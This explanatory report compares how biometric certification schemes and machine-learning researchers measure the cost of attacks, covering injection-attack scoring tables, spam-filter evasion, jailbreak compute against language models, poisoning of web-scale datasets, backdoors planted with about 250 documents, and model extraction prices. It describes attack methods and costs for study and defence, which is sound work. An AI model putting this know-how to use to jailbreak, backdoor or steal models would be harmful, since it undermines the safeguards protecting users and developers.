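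Random challenges can make the fake much harder to prepare. If the app asks for five different movements in a random order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. An impostor would need a video for each order or would have to generate the fake live, which usually leaves more detectable flaws. The proposal suggests that more than a hundred possible orders can prevent attacks prepared in advance.

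Laboratories score the method and the instrument as one attack, so the rating applies to the whole product. A good rating therefore doesn't prove that the detector is good. For instance, virtual cameras are easier to install on a computer than on a phone, where the attacker may need expert skills, so the same detector could get a better rating in a phone app than on a website.

iBeta's David Yambay defends this approach in *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another sponsored post on Biometric Update. He counts it as a positive result when another part of the system stops the attack. This is reasonable for a buyer of the complete product, but less helpful to a developer who wants to reuse the detector elsewhere.

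### The seven factors and their points

The proposal adapts the European method for smartcards, which scores identification and exploitation separately. The contents list in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* shows that the published CEN specification uses the same seven factors. The points below come from the ISO/IEC proposal, with identification first and exploitation second. An asterisk means "not practical".

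| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time, in working days | under one hour 0/0; under one day 1/3; under three days 2/4; under seven days 3/6; under 25 days 6/8; over 25 days 10/10; not practical */* |
| Expertise | layperson 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/6; multiple bespoke 6/10; not practical */* |
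| Access to the target | easy 0/0; moderate 2/2; difficult 4/4 |
| Access to biometric characteristics | not needed or easy 0/0; moderate 4/4; difficult 8/8 |
| Degree of scrutiny | none 0/0; overseen 2/3; not practical */* |

One of the two factors specific to biometrics is access to the victim's biometric characteristics. Access is rated easy if the attacker can find what they need online, as with most faces and voices. It is moderate if the attacker probably has to meet the victim, for example to trick them into giving a sample. It is difficult if the attacker needs special equipment and the victim's full cooperation, as for some images of the iris. The FIDO Alliance, by contrast, rates video of a face one level harder to obtain than a photograph.

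The score for degree of scrutiny depends on who is watching and how thoroughly they check. An attack scores 2 or 3 points if a trained operator makes a quick remote check. If a guard stands next to the user and checks thoroughly, the laboratory can mark the attack "not practical" because it judges that no attacker would dare to try. It can also do this when an attack seems possible only for a powerful organisation such as an intelligence agency.

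The factor for access to the target partly corrects for steps the evaluators took to make the attack easier. If they turned off the limit on the number of tries, the attack gets 2 points for that phase. If they turned off a critical defence, such as the check for virtual cameras, it gets 4. This correction seems small, because the disabled defence might have stopped the attack altogether.

The total can be anything from 0 to 89, and the proposal divides it into five bands:

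- 0 to 9 points: no rating
- 10 to 19: Basic
- 20 to 29: Enhanced Basic
- 30 to 39: Moderate/Substantial
- 40 and above: High

A single "not practical" mark overrides the total. The band names resemble those of the Common Criteria but don't correspond exactly. For example, the proposal matches Enhanced Basic to AVA_VAN.2, while the Common Criteria manual matches it to AVA_VAN.3.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft, keeps the same points and bands. It renames the identification phase "discovery" because in biometrics "identification" already means searching for one person among many.

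### Test days and the pass rule

The developer chooses one of three evaluation levels, with names taken from the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

| Evaluation level | Time for the evaluation | Minimum tests | Scores of the attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory | no attacks | 0 to 19 |
| Substantial | 25 person-days | 10 species of instrument, 2 methods | 0 to 39 |
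| High | at least 30 person-days | 15 species of instrument, 3 methods | 0 and above |

The time has to cover the whole evaluation, including the paperwork, making the fakes and writing the final report. At Substantial and High, evaluators also have to try methods and instruments that are missing from the developer's description of the threats, so a developer can't hide a weakness just by leaving it out. At Basic, nobody has to attack the product, so the requirement to resist easy attacks rests on a statement of conformity.

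In the injection test, evaluators look for a reproducible way past the system. An attack counts as identified once it succeeds, and as exploited once the evaluators have repeated it successfully at least once. The product fails if the attack's band is at or below the level of the evaluation. Two successes can therefore be enough to fail a product, however many attempts fail in between. FIDO testing instead estimates how often a given fake works, so a product can pass at the stricter FIDO limit even if a fake succeeds in 10 of 150 transactions.

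A detector could stop every attack by rejecting everybody. To rule this out, the laboratory also runs at least 300 transactions with legitimate users. The rate of wrongful rejections has to match the developer's stated figure. ISO/IEC recommends a maximum of 15%, or about one legitimate user in seven, which a bank might still find too high.

A smartcard passes at High if the easiest successful attack scores in the High band, whereas a product fails at High under the injection rule if an attack in that band succeeds. The proposal labels its bands "resistance", as the smartcard scheme does, but its pass rule makes sense only if the label describes how difficult the attack is.

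The vendor iProov reports in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its liveness check passed at High. The check blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing, which was longer than the minimum. It wrongly rejected only 1.3% of users, so it did not succeed simply by rejecting people. Even so, Carta warns in his own account of the method that no system is invulnerable.

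### Two attacks scored

Two hypothetical attacks on the bank's app show how the points work. In the first, an impostor finds a public video of a customer and replays it into the app with standard software. Someone with moderate skill needs a few hours to work out the method. A layperson with the instructions can then repeat the attack in under an hour.

The second attack is tailored to this app. Experts in facial animation and phone security spend about four weeks on it, using documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. They build bespoke equipment, arrange a meeting to record the victim and have to get past an operator who checks users remotely. A proficient attacker can then repeat the attack within a day using the same equipment and recording, but has to adjust it to the final system's settings.

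| Factor | Replayed video | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1/0 | 6/3 |
| Expertise | 2/0 | 7/2 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0/0 | 2/0 |
| Equipment | 0/0 | 4/6 |
| Access to the target | 0/0 | 2/2 |
| Access to biometric characteristics | 0/0 | 4/0 |
| Degree of scrutiny | 0/0 | 2/3 |
| Sum for each phase | 3/0 | 27/16 |
| Total | 3 | 43 |

Suppose both attacks succeed when the app is evaluated at the Substantial level. The replayed video scores 3, well below the limit of 39, so the app fails. If the developer blocks the video, the app can pass even though the tailored attack still works. That attack scores 43, which is in the High band, and the evaluators record it as a residual risk. The developer may keep the evaluators' report private, so a bank that sees only the result might never learn of the risk.

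The tailored attack is only 4 points above the limit, so fairly small changes would alter the result. If the evaluators classed the equipment as specialised instead of bespoke, they would take off 2 points in each phase, and the app would fail with a total of 39. It would also fail if the bank removed the remote operator's supervision, because the score would drop to 38 even though the detector was unchanged.

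The attack by the specialists who spent eight months studying the app scores at least 25 points in the general Common Criteria table, and the app does not fail at any level. Suppose the specialists inject their fake faces and need only public information, ordinary equipment and photographs from social media. Under the ISO/IEC proposal, the identification phase scores 10 for time and 5 for expertise. If a proficient attacker can use their software within a day, exploitation adds 3 for time and 2 for expertise. The total is 20, or Enhanced Basic, and the app should fail at Substantial.

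Most of the difference comes from time. Eight months score 19 points in the general table but only 10 in the identification phase here, because the points stop rising after 25 working days. This cap seems sensible for software that others can reuse. But a laboratory with 25 person-days would be unlikely to discover such an attack, so the app could easily pass despite a weakness that counts as a failure under the rules.

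### Does the High level stop at 49 points?

When iBeta launched its injection tests in 2026, Yambay told Biometric Update that the limits were 39 points for Level 2 and 49 for Level 3. The Level 2 limit matches the top of the Substantial range, but the Level 3 limit doesn't match the ISO/IEC drafts, in which High starts at 40 points and has no upper limit.

The difference could decide whether a product passes. Under the drafts' pass rule, a product fails at High if an attack rated at 55 points succeeds, unless some part of the attack is "not practical". With a limit of 49, the same attack would be a residual risk. Totals can reach 89, so such a limit would exclude a large part of the scale.

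The later dates on some editions of the European specification appear to come from national republication, so a revision is probably not the explanation. iBeta cites a 2025 edition, and *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), from the Swedish standards institute SIS, is later still. The 2025 edition listed by iTeh Standards is Slovenian and identical to CEN's text of November 2024. The Swedish edition has the same scope and length (37 pages) as CEN's text, and SIS calls it a first edition. A standards shop's listing for CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) also describes the 2024 text as the latest.

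There is therefore no sign that the tables changed in 2026. The figure of 49 might come from the European table, if that table has an upper limit that the ISO/IEC drafts lack, or from iBeta's own test plan. It could also be a mistake, since Yambay introduced the numbers with "I believe". Until the source is clear, a buyer comparing certificates at High should ask each laboratory which limit it used.

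The international standard is planned for publication in 2027. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics expect it to keep the weighted scores, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. They also warn that an attacker who can inject data can repeat the attack at volume, while presentation attacks are generally manual and small in scale. The exploitation score doesn't reflect how many accounts the attacker could reach.

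A separate project, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*, aims to make tests of deepfake detectors comparable and repeatable. For injection attacks, each laboratory currently chooses which attacks to try, so two products can pass at the same level after being tested against different attacks. Experts are discussing a minimum list of methods that every laboratory would have to recognise.

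## What do machine-learning researchers count as the cost of an attack?

Machine-learning researchers usually report one quantity at a time, chosen to suit the attack class, whereas certification laboratories add up points for several kinds of effort. For evasion, researchers report the size of the change to the input, the number of queries or the amount of computation. For poisoning, they report how much of the training data the attacker controls, sometimes with a price. For model extraction, they report the bill for the queries. Other researchers can check these figures more easily than a score that evaluators agreed on in discussion. But the figures mostly leave out the attacker's skill and preparation time, which can decide a certification score.

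### The size of the change

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined a cost for evasion using the example of a spammer. The spammer has an ideal advertisement, but the filter blocks it. He can get it through by adding or disguising words, and each change makes the advertisement a little less effective. The cost of a changed message x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵢᵃ is the value of feature i in the ideal message, xᵢ is its value in the changed one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. In a spam filter, a feature might be the presence of a particular word (1 if it is there, 0 if not). Suppose it costs 5 to disguise the product's name and 1 to change any other word. A spammer who disguises the name and adds three harmless words pays 5 + 3 = 8.

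The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message the filter lets through. It measures how much of his advertisement the spammer has to sacrifice, not how hard he has to work. Lowd and Meek measured part of the work separately, as the number of queries. In their scenario, the spammer makes a query by sending a message to a test account and seeing whether the filter blocks it.

Lowd and Meek studied linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer doesn't know the weights, but he starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. They proved that when every word costs the same to change, he can always find an accepted message at no more than twice the minimal cost. The number of queries he needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features.

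To see how many queries an attack takes in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two common types of linear spam filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer chose his changes from 23,000 dictionary words, from the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or from 1,000 random words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

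| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

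The spammer can send fewer queries if he changes more words. Against naive Bayes, using the list of common words cuts the median number of queries by about 90% but raises the number of words he has to change from 23 to 34. Neither number alone shows which attack costs less. The medians also understate the attacker's cost, because they exclude the runs in which he never got started (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy).

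We can convert queries into time only if we know how fast the target answers. At one message per second, 25,000 queries take about seven hours, which scores 0 for elapsed time in the general Common Criteria table. The median of 261,000 takes three days and scores 1, while the worst case of 6,472,000 takes about 75 days and scores 10. If the filter suspended the test account after 100 messages, the spammer would need many accounts. A bank's app that locks after three failures would make this kind of search almost impossible, although the attack would require the same number of queries.

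### Lp distance

For most evasion attacks, researchers now measure the change to the input as an Lp distance. If the attacker changes feature i, such as the brightness of a pixel, by δᵢ, the distance is

Lp = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Three versions of the Lp distance are common. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, L0 is the number of features that change, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. L0 and L∞ are limiting cases of the Lp formula. Lowd and Meek's cost with every weight set to 1 is the L1 distance, which equals the L0 distance when each feature records only whether a word is present.

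The choice of distance measure can change which of two attacks counts as smaller. Suppose one attack changes two pixels, by 3 and 4 brightness levels, and another changes 100 pixels by one level each. The first has an L0 distance of 2, an L2 distance of √(9 + 16) = 5 and an L∞ distance of 4. The second has distances of 100, 10 and 1. The two-pixel attack is smaller by L0 and L2 but larger by L∞.

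A short distance is supposed to mean that a person looking at the picture would not notice the change. Distance is therefore closer to the "degree of scrutiny" in the scoring of injection attacks than to any of the five general factors. It is less meaningful for malware, because nobody looks at the individual bytes and the attacker cares only whether the altered program still runs. An impostor who holds up a printed photograph also has no reason to keep the distance small.

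### Adding computing time

Distance also ignores how long the attacker's computer takes to find the change. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, therefore measured an attack's budget as

B = Lp + θT

where T is the computing time and θ is the weight the attacker gives to it. With θ = 0, only distance counts, as in most studies. With θ = 2, time counts twice as much as distance. Suppose one attack has a distance of 0.2 and a time of 0.3 (on a suitable scale), and another has a distance of 0.3 and a time of 0.05. At θ = 0 the budgets are 0.2 and 0.3, so the first attack is cheaper. At θ = 1 they are 0.5 and 0.35, and the second is cheaper.

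Sheatsley and colleagues noticed that well-known evasion attacks are built from interchangeable parts. They identified six choices that an attack's designer makes, such as which distance to use and which optimisation method to follow. The choices have 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 4 options, which gives 576 combinations, of which only eight were known attacks.

They compared all 576 attacks with a hypothetical one, the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at every budget does as well as the best real attack at that budget. For example, suppose attack A reduces a classifier's accuracy to 60% at a budget of 0.1 and 40% at a budget of 0.5, while attack B reduces it to 80% and 5%. The Pareto Ensemble Attack would reduce it to 60% and 5%. Each real attack's score is the area between its curve of accuracy against budget and the Pareto Ensemble Attack's curve, and a smaller area is better. An attack that works moderately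 well at every budget can therefore score better than one that is excellent at a single budget.

The tests covered seven datasets: three of images, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. Even when only distance was counted, the known attacks did not need the least change. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the best new L2 attack pushed accuracy below 1% with half as much change as the best known one. The improvement was 41% for L0 and 8% for L∞.

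The result of this traditional test also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Two known attacks, DeepFool and FAB, removed most of the classifier's accuracy with almost no change to the images but never got it below the 1% threshold. The test therefore assigned them an infinite cost, although for many purposes they were among the lowest-cost attacks available.

For the L∞ distance, the attacks that ranked well when computing time was ignored also ranked well when it counted double. For the L0 distance, counting time at all changed the order considerably. Rankings carried over well between similar datasets, such as the two network-traffic datasets, but those from CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, didn't carry over to any other dataset.

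Changing the defence changed the att
ack rankings most. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. On the handwritten digits, when distance was measured in L2 and time was ignored, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. A researcher who tests a new defence with the attacks that worked best against the old model may therefore overestimate how much effort an attacker needs to beat it.

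The budget formula shares a weakness with certification tables, because both require someone to decide how much one kind of effort is worth in terms of another. Sheatsley and colleagues deal with this openly by trying values of θ from 0 to 2. But they tested only white-box attacks, so the budget includes nothing for obtaining the model, and T covers only the time the computer runs, not the time spent inventing the attack.

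### Computation against language models

For language models, researchers often report the attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts. This counts every attempt equally, although one may require a hundred times as much computation as another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Unlike running time, the number of FLOPs doesn't depend on which chip the attacker uses.

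A language model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs, for a 250-token answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this formula to three kinds of jailbreak:

- A template attack puts the request into one of eight stock disguises. Each attempt costs one answer from the target, plus the work of a second model that judges whether the attack succeeded.
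- A rewriting attack uses another language model to revise the request after each failure, which adds that model's computation to the cost.
- A gradient attack uses white-box access to calculate which changes to the request are likely to help. At each step it tests 128 candidates, so a step against the 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 180 TFLOPs if the text is 100 tokens long.

Each attack could take up to ten steps per request and stopped as soon as it succeeded. The risk after a given number of steps is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then. Plotting this risk against the average computation spent per request gives a risk-compute curve. The main measure is the computation at which the risk first reaches 50%.

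Suppose each step of an attack takes 5 TFLOPs, and the attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests at the first step and on another 25 at the second. The attacker runs 100 first steps and 70 second steps, which take 850 TFLOPs in total, or 8.5 per request. The risk after two steps is 55%, so the computation to 50% risk is 8.5 TFLOPs.

The table gives this measure for HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests. "Not reached" means the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten steps.

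| Model | Template (TFLOPs) | Rewriting (TFLOPs) | Gradient (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| after fine-tuning on example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| after training on preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
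| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The four versions of Tulu 3 come from successive stages of training. The first round of fine-tuning made the model much more expensive to attack, but later stages undid part of that gain. After reinforcement learning, the last stage, the template attack cost about half as much as it had after fine-tuning.

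Larger models cost more to attack, especially with the gradient attack. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the cost of the gradient attack rose twentyfold, while the cost of the template attack rose 2.8 times. The template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten steps. An attacker would choose the template attack because it costs less, so the twentyfold increase for the gradient attack adds little protection.

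Extra safety training helped protect Qwen3 4B against the template and rewriting attacks but made it more vulnerable to the gradient attack, whose success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used requests in natural language, which look nothing like the strings a gradient attack produces. In the safety-trained model, the template attack's cost varied about fivefold between categories of harm. It was among the lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment.

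The 50% threshold hides differences between attacks that never reach it, much as the 1% threshold did for DeepFool. Neither the rewriting attack nor the gradient attack reached 50% against the fine-tuned Tulu 3, but the rewriting attack increased risk about seven times as much per unit of computation.

An attacker can also avoid most of the computation by developing a gradient attack on a small open model and reusing the result on another model. In the transfer test, this worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and more computation didn't raise the success rate much. The paper gives two different names for the model on which the attack was developed, so it is unclear how much computation the attacker saved.

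The judge does nearly all the computation in a template attack on the smallest target, because it has 8 billion parameters, sixteen times as many as that target. A real attacker could read the answer instead of using a judge. Without the judge, the template attack's computation would rise much more than 2.8 times between the smallest and largest models, though it would remain far below the gradient attack's. The totals also seem too low and are best treated as rough. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's input as roughly 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which by their formula requires at least 29 TFLOPs per attempt, more than many of the totals in the table.

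The gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The other attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. All of these times score 0 in the general table, and ENISA's smartcard scheme counts a high-end graphics card as standard equipment. A twentyfold difference in computation can therefore leave a certification score unchanged.

FLOPs also leave out the work of inventing the attack. The eight disguises in the template attack took almost no computation to use because other people had already invented them. In the smartcard scheme's terms, the study measures the exploitation phase and omits the identification phase. None of the three attacks was adaptive, so a team that designed an attack for a particular model might need less computation but more working time. A later section covers research that measures the working hours and money needed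 to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

### The share of the training data

Studies of poisoning often describe the attacker's effort as the share of training examples he controls. This share is easy to compute in an experiment, but it doesn't show how he would gain control of the examples or what that would cost.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measure the cost of an attack in money. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training a model on one has to download the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. The cost of controlling part of the dataset is therefore the price of the domains. Carlini and colleagues sorted the domains by price per image, cheapest first, and added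 up the prices.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domain names and controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 204,000 images, at no more than half a cent each. Older datasets were often cheaper to poison because more of their domain names had expired. But even for COYO-700M, which came out during the research, control of 0.1% of the images could be bought for under $1,000 on the day of release.

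To test whether so few images could be enough for an attack, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases. A similar attack on a filter for sexual content succeeded more than 90% of the time. The poisoned images all came from web addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

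These prices are now out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed since it was listed. The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. Even in 2023, the price depended on timing, because a buyer could affect only people who downloaded the dataset after the purchase.

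The $60 covers only the domain names. It leaves out the work of discovering the weakness and making and testing the poisoned images. The researchers trained a model on 16 specialised graphics chips as part of this work. They assumed a "relatively unskilled" attacker, which seems fair for someone who repeats the purchase with instructions but less convincing for the first person to think of it.

Timing can limit an attacker more than money does. The same researchers examined datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit for free. Moderators usually remove malicious edits within minutes, so an attacker would have to make them just before the snapshot. An evaluator would count this constraint under window of opportunity, but an estimate in dollars would leave it out.

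### The number of poisoned documents

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models should be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the rest had half or twice that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the model was meant to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise write normally.

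The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had become noticeably worse. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded on models of every size, and the increase was more than 200 by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, they made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack on the largest model therefore looks more than twenty times easier when effort is measured as a share of the training data, but equally hard when it is measured by the number of documents.

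Forecasts for larger models depend on whether the attack is measured by the number of poisoned documents or by their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes easier as models grow, because the attacker needs about the same number of documents and has more places to put them. Someone who relied on the percentage would conclude that it becomes harder. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which would be about 7,000 documents of the length used here for the 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 documents, or 260 million tokens, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

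The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another experiment, a backdoor switched the model from English to German. That attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them appeared close together in training.

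The figure of 250 documents applies to simple behaviours in fairly small models, and more complicated behaviours may need more. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the safety training that developers normally add. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor that switched languages.

A count of documents doesn't measure effort either. Writing 250 documents is quick, but the attacker has to get them into the data that a developer collects, filters and finally uses. The cost of doing so depends on the developer's practices, and Souly and colleagues didn't estimate it. Multiplying their 250 documents by the 2023 price of an image would be a mistake, because text datasets are put together differently.

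### The price of copying a model

For model extraction, the attacker's main expense is often the bill for using the model. If he sends q queries of t tokens each at a price of r per token, and then uses a graphics chip for h hours at an hourly rate of g, he pays

C = qtr + hg

Some researchers report only the cost of queries. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes an attack to discover the settings a provider uses to choose each next word. In the worst case, the attack took about 400,000 queries of 5 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. At the prices of four models then on sale, those tokens would have cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40. The attacker does the same work in all four cases, so the fiftyfold difference reflects only the provider's prices.

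*Can't Steal?* (2022) includes both terms in the cost of copying an image encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Copying one took 0.62 hours on a chip that cost $2.934 an hour, or about $1.82. The total was $11.83, so the remaining $10 or so must have paid for around 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. Training a similar encoder from scratch took 20 hours and cost $58.68.

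Comparing the cost of stealing a model with the cost of training one shows whether theft would pay, which certification scores don't measure. A copy that costs $11.83 is attractive when training one costs $58.68, but not if the model is available for free.

Copying commercial models was also cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying embedding models, the text counterpart of image encoders. The queries cost about $88 for a model from OpenAI and $68 for one from Cohere, and the whole project cost less than $300. Cohere's model seemed easier to copy, probably because its design was easier to guess. Knowledge of the target therefore probably affected the result, but the dollar figures don't account for it.

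Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted exact information from language models OpenAI was selling. They recovered the width of a model (the number of values it uses internally to represent each token) and, for two models, its last layer of parameters. They distinguish two costs. Token cost is the amount of text the attacker sends and receives, which determines the bill. Query cost is the number of queries, which determines how long the attack takes if the provider limits queries per minute. Some attacks save time by sending more tokens per query, which costs more money.

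| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for attacks the researchers chose not to carry out, to protect the models. All the figures refer to a small part of each model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to the other layers. The $8,000 would therefore pay for stealing only that part of GPT-3.5, not the whole model.

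The figures are also out of date. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, restricting features the attack relied on. The attack cost about a tenth as much when a customer could use two particular features in the same query, so a provider could raise the price about tenfold just by forbidding the combination. The price of extraction depends on the rules for using a model as well as the model itself, so it can change suddenly even if the model stays the same.

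### What the units leave out

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to cover more of the attacker's effort. Their framework records the steps an attacker has to complete, the time taken and the hardware used. They tested it by poisoning a small model that recognises German road signs. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of a processor's capacity and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

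The researchers concluded that these values can't sensibly be combined into one, because steps, seconds and memory have no common unit. Certifiers solve the problem by assigning points, though the assignment is somewhat arbitrary. The step count is also crude, since choosing a pattern for the trigger and training a second model each count as one step. The 1,037 seconds include the time needed to train the poisoned model, which the victim might do in a real attack. Steps and seconds both measure an attack that somebody has already designed, and the researchers took theirs from a software library.

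The table compares the units with the five certification factors. "Partly" means the unit reflects some of what an evaluator would consider under that factor.

| Unit | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge of the target | Window of opportunity | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lp distance | no | no | no | no | no |
| Number of queries | partly: time spent querying | no | no | partly: amount of access | no |
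| Computing time or FLOPs | partly: running time | no | no | no | partly |
| Share or number of poisoned items | no | no | no | partly: amount of access | no |
| Price of controlling training data | no | no | no | partly: price of access | no |
| Bill for extraction | partly: chip hours | no | no | partly: price of access | partly |
| Steps, seconds and hardware | partly: running time | partly: number of steps | partly: number of steps | no | yes |

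Knowledge of the target is missing from most rows, but papers usually state it as an assumption (white-box or black-box access). Expertise and preparation time are harder to determine, since papers rarely report how skilled the attackers had to be or how many months they spent on failed attempts.

The $4 attack on OpenAI's ada model could fall into any band of the general Common Criteria scale, depending on how long it took, including the time spent inventing it. Suppose an evaluator judged that the attack needed an expert (6 points) with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment (0 points each). If the elapsed time was a day, the total would be 6 points, or Basic. A month would make it 10 (Enhanced-Basic), three months 16 (Moderate), five months 21 (High), and more than six months 25 (beyond High).

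## Do cheap attacks that know nothing of the detector work as well as sophisticated ones?

Cheap attacks often work well enough against systems in everyday use that attackers have little reason to try anything harder. But when researchers try several attacks on the same detector, those made with more knowledge of it usually succeed far more often. These findings are compatible because an attacker whose cheap attack already works gains little from a better one.

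In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) collected much of the evidence from practice. Some of them work for security companies or Meta, so they had information that academic researchers rarely see. The attackers in their case studies mostly seem to manage without the gradient attacks common in research.

### Spam on Facebook

Research papers on evading spam filters usually assume that a single model classifies each message as blocked or allowed, and that the sender can see the result. Facebook's system has four layers. One looks for automation, such as scripts and bots, and another for fake or stolen accounts. A third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the last layer examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

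A spammer has to get past all four layers, and if he fails he usually can't tell which one stopped him. Facebook may also respond to the same post differently at different times, by banning the account, removing the post, asking the user to prove that he is human, or waiting. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of test messages to learn what a filter would accept. On Facebook, the automation layer would probably stop him long before he had learned anything.

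This case study describes how the system works but doesn't report the number of attacks or their success rates, so we can't tell from it how often low-effort attacks get through. It does show that a spammer must do more than fool the content model, so a test of that model alone will underestimate the effort needed.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords. The second case study uses the logs of a commercial detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the sites they might be imitating. Phishers can't see how it works, and may not know that it exists, so their attacks are close to zero-knowledge. Pages that the detector can't classify confidently go to human analysts.

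In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked these by hand, looking for pages that someone might have altered to mislead the model. They had found 100 after checking 4,600, and stopped there. Nearly all the rest were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple visual tricks, mostly changing, blurring, cropping or leaving out a company's name or logo. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades. No trick appeared on more than 25 pages, but the counts add up to 147, which means many pages used more than one. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that attackers used gradients to compute any of these changes, though they concede that nobody can be certain without asking the attacker.

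The study shows which methods phishers use, but not how often the methods work. A page that leaves the detector uncertain has not necessarily succeeded, since analysts may still block it. Altered pages were also rare. If the unchecked half of the uncertain pages resembled the checked half, there were about 200 that month among hundreds of thousands of inputs. Many other simple attempts may have failed outright, and the sample would not include them.

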